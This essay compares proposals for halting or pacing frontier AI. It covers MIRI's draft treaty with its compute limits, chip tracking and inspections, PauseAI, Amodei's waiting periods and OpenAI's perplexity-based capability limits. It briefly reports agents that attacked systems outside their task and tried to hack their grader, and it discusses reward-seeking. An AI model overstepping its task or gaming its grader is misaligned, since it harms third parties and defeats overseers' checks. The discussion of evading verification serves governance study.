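The treaty would also require the owner of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to house it in a registered and monitored data centre within 120 days. Owners could keep their chips and still use them to run existing models. Chip factories would have to accept monitoring or stop making AI chips, and member countries would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty.

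Members would also restrict research on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, on faster AI chips, and on spreading training across many small sites. Research on specific applications, such as diagnosing diseases, could continue.

A country that suspected cheating could request a short-notice inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the treaty's Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so either country could veto an inspection of its own sites. A veto would arouse suspicion, though a government might also use one to protect ordinary military secrets. The treaty's inspections are therefore weakest in the most important case, when the United States or China suspects the other of running a secret project, and each would have to rely on its own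 spies and satellites.

Penalties would start with sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage or bomb the project, whether or not the host country had joined the treaty. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment.

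The treaty has no end date, and none of its fifteen articles sets a test for lifting the halt. Scher and colleagues separately suggest some conditions, including several years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse. They think this could take decades. The United States and China could each veto looser limits, so either could prolong the halt after the other wanted to end it. Bostrom's fear of a permanent ban is more reasonable under these rules than under a halt that expires unless governments renew it.

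### Other plans for stopping

PauseAI (2024) asks for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Large training runs and the release of new models would need the agency's approval. Developers could train general-purpose systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee safety, and PauseAI accepts that they might never be able to. It sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit, and adds separate tests for a model's size and expected abilities. Anthony Aguirre's Keep the Future Human gives 10²⁷ FLOP as an example of a limit, a thousand times MIRI's. The limits differ so much partly because nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a dangerous system.

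PauseAI calls for a treaty that includes China, which is the part of its proposal that its defenders usually quote. It also says that individual countries "can and should" pause right now, especially the United States. But it concedes that no country will give up its competitive advantage for long if others carry on, which is why it wants a treaty.

Krueger's sequence of conditional pauses starts with company leaders and then moves to governments. According to Sloan's *Stop AI march*, protesters who marched from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's made a similar demand, asking the head of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause if every other major company credibly did the same. Such a promise would not require a company to pause until its rivals joined, so it would be hard to justify a refusal by fear of falling behind. But companies would still need a way to check that their rivals'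 commitments were credible.

In *Stop AI Now*, Krueger puts the steps in a different order, with the American government first deciding to stop and then seeking an agreement with China. He does not want the government to rely on a unilateral pause, because it "expires" when rivals catch up. He expects the negotiations to take a long time, so he wants them to start before anyone can see exactly where the danger lies.

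Krueger's preferred agreement would go further than MIRI's. In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, an interview with Mattila, he said the simplest course was to get rid of the giant data centres, all recent AI chips and the advanced techniques for making them. People would keep their ordinary computers but lose much of the AI they use now. But a country that broke the agreement would have to rebuild the industry first. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, estimates that copying the chip supply chain would take even an advanced country more than a decade. Under MIRI's treaty the chips would still exist, so a country could start a forbidden training run almost at once.

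Another alternative is a joint laboratory in which the United States and China would build advanced AI together. Each government could watch the other's researchers, and neither would have to fear losing to the other. In the two-builder model, this would replace the risk of a race, p, with the risk of a single builder, q, which helps a great deal if one careful project would probably succeed. Scher and colleagues reject a joint project for now because nobody knows how to align superintelligence, but they would consider a globally monitored one when the halt ended. Even a joint laboratory would need inspectors to check that nobody was running a rival project in secret.

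### Counting chips and finding data centres

To check a halt, inspectors would need to know where the world's AI chips are and what they are doing. New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest circuits. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* reports that these machines have remote kill switches, mainly in case China invades Taiwan. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factory and track each one to a registered data centre, but they would also need access to China's own chip factories.

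Counting chips at the factory misses the ones people already have. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If 1% of the lower figure stayed hidden and someone connected those 1,000 chips, they could reach the 10²⁴ limit in 12 days. Sales records would help find hidden chips, but the records are worst for smuggled ones. A software update could make chips report their location, but an owner hiding chips could refuse to install it.

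Large data centres are much harder to hide. One H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much as a small city. Satellites can spot the power lines, substations and waste heat. MIRI's researchers would also have inspectors visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use similar amounts of power, in case someone had turned one into a data centre.

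The table combines their estimates of how fast different clusters could break the training limit with their schedule for registering them.

| Chips in the cluster (H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by | Best ways for foreign inspectors to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | day 1 | satellites, power use, sales records |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | day 1 | satellites, power use, sales records |
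| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 | sales records, site visits, informants |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 | sales records, site visits, informants |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 | sales records, black-market monitoring, informants |

Finding the biggest sites first would quickly bring most of the world's AI chips under watch. Clusters of about 100 to 1,000 chips would be harder to find because they are too small for satellites to detect reliably, yet they can break the limit within months. The treaty's deadline is optimistic, since it gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, while the schedule allows two years to find the smallest.

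### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to tell whether it is training a new model or running an existing one. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does. If inspectors replace the cables with slower ones, the chips can still run a model for users but can't easily train a large one. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use, and rerun a sample of the work to check whether the operator had described it truthfully. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

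Much of the better verification technology does not exist yet. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They could, for example, install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides trust, where computers could check sensitive information without revealing it to the other side. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes pilots under way to prove claims such as "this compute is only being used for inference" (running finished models). Scher and colleagues expect chips with secure built-in monitoring to take another two to five years. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site.

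Inspectors might also need to look closely at the computations themselves. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that it isn't enough to check totals, such as the FLOP used in training or the share of computing used for training. But the more inspectors see, the more they could learn about a company's methods or a government's secrets.

A halt is easier to check than a milder agreement in one respect, because inspectors don't have to measure what a model can do. Under MIRI's treaty, any unapproved training run above the computing limit is a violation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the example of a milder rule, under which states may deploy powerful models widely only after evaluating their risks. To enforce it, inspectors would need reliable tests of what models can do. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research says AI's abilities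 are still growing faster than evaluators can test them. In July the AI Futures Project proposed a "verified slowdown" between America and China, Axios reported. That plan could face the same problem if governments tried to limit abilities rather than computing.

But MIRI's plan depends on its researchers' 2025 judgement that existing models did not clearly seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. That judgement now looks doubtful because, as Amodei acknowledges, AI helps to build its successors. A data centre that trained nothing could still run models that designed better training methods. To prevent this, inspectors would have to monitor what the models were working on, which Scher and colleagues warn could become very difficult or even impossible as AI improves.

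### Informants and spies

Large secret projects need researchers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might reveal them. MIRI's treaty would cancel confidentiality agreements that stopped these people from reporting violations, forbid reprisals, and offer asylum to them and their families. They might be especially willing to come forward if they feared the project would kill them too.

Informants could reveal a hidden cluster of any size, including one that satellites would miss. But a government can choose loyal staff, isolate them and threaten their relatives. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for many years before a leading scientist defected. Informants make cheating riskier, but their silence could not reassure a suspicious government that nobody is cheating.

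Research is harder to monitor than hardware, since a new training method can begin as one person's idea. The treaty would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers and track where they worked, and it would place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential, which is a manageable number to watch. Monitoring the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences would be harder, and a small group with an entirely different approach might need no special chips.

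### Small projects and better methods

Anyone could own up to sixteen H100s without registering them. These chips would take two years to reach the computing limit for new training runs, but only 73 days to exceed the lower limit for further training of existing models. A hidden group could therefore download a strong open-weight model and illegally improve it on a cluster it was allowed to own. Scher and colleagues say governments might have to lower the registration threshold to eight chips, but that would only double the time to about five months. What such a group could achieve with so little computing would depend mostly on whether it had better methods.

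Better methods would also weaken every other limit. Scher and colleagues use a rate at which the computing needed to train a given model falls by two-thirds each year. If that continues, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² in a little over four years, so people could train it without telling anyone. To keep the same control over chips, governments would have to lower the limit on unregistered clusters from 16 chips to one within about two and a half years.

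Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing about sevenfold by itself. Because of such jumps, MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips, although Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research. The technical body could also tighten the limits immediately for 30 days while the United States and China decided whether to keep the change.

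A research ban would probably slow progress a good deal, because most scientists want to obey the law, publish their work and keep their jobs, but it would not stop progress completely. The treaty is better suited to delaying advances by some years than to holding AI at one level for decades, unless governments keep lowering the limits.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

In Scott Alexander's dialogue on Astral Codex Ten, a supporter of a pause promises "light-touch" monitoring, less intrusive than past nuclear inspections. MIRI's plan would be more intrusive than that, putting permanent inspectors in private data centres and letting officials decide which ideas people may publish. Mattila, who interviewed Krueger, objects that AI is ultimately code and information, so controls on it would go against the spirit of America's constitutional protection of free speech. He thinks people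 who want the state to have such powers must first show that the catastrophe is plausible.

America has some experience with such controls. Its Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. AI research has many more ordinary uses than bomb design, so a similar rule would affect far more people.

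Krueger argues that getting rid of the hardware is the way to avoid mass surveillance. If powerful AI spreads, he says, governments will either have to let people use it as they like or watch what everyone does on every computer. If nobody has the chips, governments won't have to do either. This is a good argument for acting early, but it works only while dangerous AI needs special chips. If better methods let people train it on home computers, governments would have to watch those too.

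Scher and colleagues reply that continuing on the current path threatens freedom more, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. But they also think nobody is on course to control it. For someone who shares that view, the main argument for the treaty is survival, and the danger of a dictator with a superintelligence adds little. The reply should be more persuasive to careful builders, who think control is possible and need to consider who would have it.

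### The risk of war

The treaty's most dangerous provision allows attacks on secret projects. Scher and colleagues defend it by citing precedents such as the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They think governments that understood the danger would attack a rogue project even without a treaty, and that a treaty would give them other options to try first. A government accused of cheating would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Other members would promise not to retaliate for a justified attack.

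This would be an improvement if leaders were already frightened enough to bomb each other's data centres. Otherwise, the treaty would give them a new legal justification for attacking. The Executive Council would review each attack, but the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. The promise not to retaliate binds only members, so it wouldn't stop a nuclear-armed country that had stayed outside or left from retaliating. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions, and no country has tried to make it give them up by bombing it.

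Threats of force would therefore be most credible against weak countries, while America and China would have to deter each other. That mutual deterrence resembles the threats of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, but the treaty would add inspectors who could show that a suspicious building was harmless.

### How far governments are from a halt

Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will for their treaty. One reader of Krueger's *Stop AI* called his plan to dismantle the chip supply chain "basically impossible" and feared that the damage would leave society unable to make technological progress. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft treaty argues that political will for many policies is lacking "right up until it suddenly isn't". A near miss or a surge of public concern could change what leaders are willing to do.

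MIRI therefore suggests working up to the treaty in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure and start tracking chips at home. They would then open secure lines of communication and tell each other about major training runs in advance. After that, they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The monitoring technology may take years to develop, so a government that wants to be able to halt in a crisis would have to start work on it well before then. *Pacing the Frontier* also calls for this early work, though many of its signatories do not want a halt.

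Governments have barely started down this path. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to have outsiders test AI "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

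The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Meta's absence fits the views of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who said in July that tightly controlling AI would be "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The absence of the two governments matters much more, because a halt would depend on them and they declined even a promise that would have required very little of them.

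Two weeks later the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The framework could set up the kind of technical body that both MIRI and PauseAI want. It could also be a set of principles that nobody enforces, and a year is very little time to negotiate anything stronger.

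In September, America and China agreed to a hotline on AI incidents, which is closer to MIRI's path because it belongs to the second stage. But the two governments have not agreed to tell each other about major training runs, let alone limit them.

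## What the careful builders propose

Companies and national governments could each begin much of the careful builders' programme alone, before America and China agree on anything. The programme has also quickly become stricter. In 2025 Anthropic supported laws requiring companies to publish their safety procedures, and by November 2026 its chief executive wanted a legal limit on how fast AI could improve itself.

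### From transparency to aviation-style tests

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explains why Anthropic first asked for so little. In 2023 and 2024 the company thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, or threaten humanity by misbehaving on its own. But nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Waiting was also risky, because people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

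Transparency laws were a compromise under which companies would disclose their safety procedures and tests, and report serious incidents. Legislators could later use that evidence to write stricter rules. Anthropic supported SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois, and asked for a similar federal standard.

By June 2026, when the essay came out, Amodei thought the evidence had arrived, above all in the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. He wanted the government to regulate frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed. Independent testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If they found unacceptable risks, the government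 could block or reverse the model's release.

The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Private testers might recruit experts more easily, but they could become lenient if the companies they tested paid them. Amodei would let the government block a model only on the grounds of the four listed dangers, so that officials couldn't use the power to punish a company they disliked.

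The comparison with aircraft has a weakness, because an AI model can do damage while its developer is still working on it, whereas an airliner can't crash before it leaves the factory. Amodei's proposal dealt with this only partly, through rules on security and prompt incident reporting. He also wrote that AI might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and would then need tougher rules, but he didn't want to go further than the dangers already emerging required.

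### Why Amodei wants to slow down

Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked for much more. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, points out how far Amodei's position had moved since January, when he thought slowing AI down was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would continue if democracies held back.

One of his reasons was that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and he feared the research could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. Then in November, METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

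His other reason was the Hugging Face incident. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task without being told to. The agents also tried to hack into the "grader", the system that scored their work. Amodei compares the swarm to a fanatical collective whose members sacrificed themselves for the group.

A test that models must pass before release would not have prevented this, because OpenAI was still evaluating the agents when they attacked. Anthropic had reported four such cases of its own by the end of September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

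These incidents are good evidence that AI agents can do harm their developers never intended, but weaker evidence for Amodei's forecast that a similar swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Whether his forecast is right depends on how fast such agents improve and whether developers learn to contain them in the meantime.

### Three steps, starting inside the companies

Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside the companies, a step he considers essential for checking any promise to slow down. Each frontier developer would give a team, from METR for example, the same kind of continuous access that employees have. The team would check whether the company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei cites a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes station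 supervisors alongside a bank's own staff.

Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei wrote in November that embedded evaluators had started work. The arrangement is weaker than in banking, because bank supervisors have legal authority while Anthropic's evaluators are there by invitation. The evaluators' job is also only to check and report, so a company that received a bad report could still continue a training run, though it would find that harder to justify in public. This is why Amodei wants governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company.

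He next proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without the government's help, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Such an agreement would let American companies use more of their country's lead over China to slow down, which none of them can do alone.

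Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance, while the United States kept its export controls. The steps don't have to come in this order. Some critics would involve the United Nations from the start, since a dangerous system built outside a coalition of democracies would threaten the coalition's members too.

Krueger's conditional pauses follow a similar order, but they end with everyone stopping, while Amodei's steps end with everyone going more slowly.

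### A law with five parts

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law that would enact much of this. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. A halt that also bound China would address only the first of these arguments. In January he thought even a slowdown was impossible, so his view of what is feasible may change again.

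The table sets out the five parts of the law, with the nearest thing Anthropic has done voluntarily.

| Part of the law | What companies would have to do | What Anthropic has done so far |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | assess the dangers of the models they release | publishes reports on its models' risks |
| Testing and auditing | let outsiders test their models and check their safety practices | agreed in October to an assessment by METR |
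| Embedded evaluators | give outsiders continuous access like an employee's | has begun working with them |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones | waits 14 days |
| Pacing | take enough time to align and safeguard their models | delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks |

Anthropic postponed the start of that training from November to January. According to The Straits Times, the company says no incident prompted the delay, which freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

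Amodei wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with both points. He adds that liability alone can't give a company enough reason to avoid a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth, because the company couldn't pay for it.

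### How a waiting period would work

The most novel part of the law is the speed limit on recursive self-improvement. For years, companies have used AI to write code that filters data or to make their chips do mathematics more efficiently, and Amodei doesn't object to that. At the other extreme, an AI might build its successor, which would build the next, with no human intervention or understanding. He calls this "full" self-improvement, thinks AI may be capable of it soon, and believes no company should attempt it.

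His waiting period is meant to separate the two. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait.

The mathematician Häggström (2026) thinks Anthropic's own version achieves almost nothing. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where nobody could stop it. Waiting 14 days for each generation would postpone that point by 84 days.

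Even 84 days is generous, as he recognises, because it assumes that research stops during each wait. In practice, researchers could carry on with the older model. If the new model would have made their work s times as fast, a wait of w days delays them by only:

w × (1 − 1/s)

The next table shows the total delay over six generations.

| Waiting period | If research stops completely | If the new model would double its speed | If the new model would make it 20% faster |
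|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 42 days | 14 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 180 days | 60 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 270 days | 90 days |

At present, a 14-day wait would be mostly symbolic, and Amodei describes it as an experiment and a small first step. But a waiting period would matter more if self-improvement became very fast. Without one, a chain of models that each built the next might pass through many generations in a few weeks. A 14-day wait would limit the chain to about 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait to six and a 90-day wait to four, not counting training time.

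The rule would also need a good definition of "significantly greater capabilities". Otherwise, a company could split one big improvement into several small ones and never have to wait. Evaluators inside the company could notice this much more easily than a regulator who saw only the released models.

### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as the reason both for this limit and for continuing to build AI. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the two men as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control of its future.

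They propose setting "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each successive threshold. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

Altman and Brockman would keep such limits even if researchers solved alignment. They argue that an AI far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control, however good its intentions. Amodei's waiting period affects how fast AI improves, while these limits would set a level AI could not pass without new safeguards.

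As written, OpenAI's proposal is close to the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Altman did not sign. Unlike the statement, it would let developers keep building until they reached a limit, and would not require public support. Neither this essay nor the one that proposes a measure for the limits names an outside body to check compliance, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

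In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary that borrows OpenAI's title, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That would be true if each company could raise its own limit whenever it liked. But if the first limit were low enough, and rose only after independent scientists had confirmed the safeguards, many in the halt camp would get much of what they want.

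### Perplexity as a yardstick

A limit on AI capability requires a way to measure it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

Developers begin by training a language model to predict the next fragment of a text, such as a word or part of one. This stage is called pretraining. They can then give the model text it has never seen and record the probability it assigned to each fragment that really came next. The results give two closely related numbers:

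- Loss = the average of −ln(probability of the correct fragment)
- Perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss, and better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code, where GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of about 2.7. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics once the loss reached about 0.76, a perplexity of about 2.1.

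Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a particular milestone.

A limit on loss has one clear advantage over the computing limits in MIRI's draft treaty. Better training methods would weaken the computing limits, but a method that lowers the loss brings the developer closer to a limit on loss. A METR employee makes a similar point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase.

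Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures, but objects that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that relying on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In that later stage of training, developers reward a model for outputs that score well, and it learns to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

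His figures show how much a cap on loss could miss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss near 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so a limit near GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

Kaplan warns that relying more on reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path". A system that learns by earning high scores may learn to pursue the score itself. The Hugging Face incident lends the warning some support, because the agents involved tried to hack their grader.

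Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability has grown about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If leading closed models behave the same way, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, so advances that now take a year would take up to about 23 months. Ivanov is unsure whether the result would hold once a cap gave companies a reason to put all their effort into later training.

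Halving the speed would still achieve far more than a 14-day wait. Kaplan's objections are therefore good reasons not to rely on loss alone, which Pachocki doesn't propose to do, but they don't justify ignoring it.

Companies can't yet compare their scores, since each uses its own code and divides text into fragments differently. Outside evaluators could largely fix this by giving every model the same secret text and measuring loss per character. Choosing the limit is harder. When OpenAI published its figures, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. MIRI has the same difficulty in choosing a limit on computing and deals with it by setting the limit very low, but a company that wants to keep building will prefer a limit it hasn't reached.

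### The White House accord

Two months before these essays, the companies had accepted much milder promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Brockman, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the title doesn't mean the accord is only about AI that far exceeds humans.

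Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino describes:

- Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including chemical, biological and cyber risks and any unintended hacking.
- An internal team to check that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
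- An independent committee of the company's board to oversee the work and receive reports from everyone involved.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, though the accord's text leaves room for later laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

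The accord brought in Google and Meta, neither of which signed the Paris Call six weeks later, and its outside auditors could become the embedded evaluators Amodei wants. But none of its four layers limits how capable a model may become or how quickly. A company whose controls all worked could comply with the accord and still build superintelligence as fast as it could. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Altman has suggested that discussing perplexity could help with this.

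### Too weak or too slow

Häggström pictures a driver in thick fog who knows that the Grand Canyon is somewhere nearby. After Amodei's first essay, Häggström compared the plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 when the driver ought to stop. After the second, he thought slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. He is angriest that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days but won't adopt it without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will too. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), a position Scott Alexander has argued against.

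Careful builders would answer that a company which falls behind loses its influence over the rest. That is a stronger argument against stopping than against waiting a little longer. If a new model makes research 20% faster, a 60-day wait sets a company back only 10 days in each generation, which a company with a one-month lead could absorb for a while. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the same wait would set the company back 30 days, and a single wait would use up its whole lead. The case for acting alone is therefore strongest now, before AI speeds up research much further.

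Mowshowitz doubts the programme's underlying assumption that good procedures and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, so he sees little benefit in a race to the top that also draws other companies into a race to build it. Tests, audits and evaluators are the right remedy if disasters come from carelessness. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, they would help much less, unless they revealed this in time for someone to stop.

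Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doesn't think the head of the company winning the race should decide how to slow it. He argues that regulation can change what the market rewards. Amodei partly meets this objection in his second essay by asking for a law and an agency with the power to lengthen the waiting period, although the first draft of the rules still comes from a company that would have to obey them.

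Other critics think pacing would slow America too much. Most of them, like House Speaker Mike Johnson, worry about China. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replies that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

If advanced AI would cure diseases, a delay also means that some people die who could have been saved. Amodei promises that progress "will still seem fast", but that doesn't help those people. He could answer better with Bostrom's model of the best time to launch superintelligence. At a risk of 10% to 20%, the best delay in the model is roughly the extra year or two that Amodei wants if research halves the risk each year, but eight months at most if research cuts it by only a tenth. Amodei's case for pacing therefore depends on alignment research going very well.

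The final table compares MIRI's draft treaty, the most detailed plan from the halt camp, with the proposals of Amodei and OpenAI.

| | Halt camp | Careful builders |
|---|---|---|
| Training | bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, with few exceptions; inspectors must approve those above 10²² | continues more slowly, with outside tests and evaluators; OpenAI would add limits on capability |
| Research | restricts work on more capable general-purpose AI and cheaper training | continues, but companies wait before using a much better model to improve later ones |
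| Trade in chips | monitors chip factories and normally bars sales to countries outside the treaty | keeps American export controls on China |
| Binding force | a treaty backed by sanctions and, as a last resort, military force | voluntary promises now; Amodei also wants a federal law and, later, international coordination |
| Who decides | the United States and China together, each with a veto | the companies for now; under Amodei's proposals, government could block a release or lengthen a wait |
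| What would trigger a stop | nothing further: the halt comes first and lasts until governments agree to lift it | a failed safety test would block a release; a capability limit would hold until safeguards were adequate; Anthropic says it would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible |

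## Whether careful builders hold back when it costs them

A careful company makes AI development safer only if it will sometimes refuse to build or release a model. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, says in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that developers need progress in safety research, good ways of evaluating risk, and "capability restraint", the ability to slow down or stop. If researchers need more time to make the next model safe, someone has to slow development, and a test that reveals a danger doesn't help if the company goes ahead anyway. Carlsmith says that people who admit researchers could need more time but oppose restraint are in effect saying that, if that happens, "our plan is to die".

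He describes two ways a company can hold back alone. It can "burn a lead", slowing down only as much as it can without falling behind, or it can drop out of the race. A company might drop out because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity, even if somebody else will. It could still publish safety research, but the companies that stayed in the race would be as dangerous as before.

Carlsmith therefore has more hope for regulation that binds every company in a country. He would make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that a system met clear safety standards, based on evidence at least as detailed as regulators demand for nuclear power or commercial flight. AI companies currently face no rules that strict, so restraint depends mostly on what they promise and whether they keep those promises.

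### OpenAI's promise to help a safer rival

The most far-reaching promise is in OpenAI's charter of April 2018. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The details would be settled case by case, but OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

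Under its charter, OpenAI would drop out and also help the safer project win. But the charter appointed nobody outside OpenAI to decide whether a rival was safe enough or close enough.

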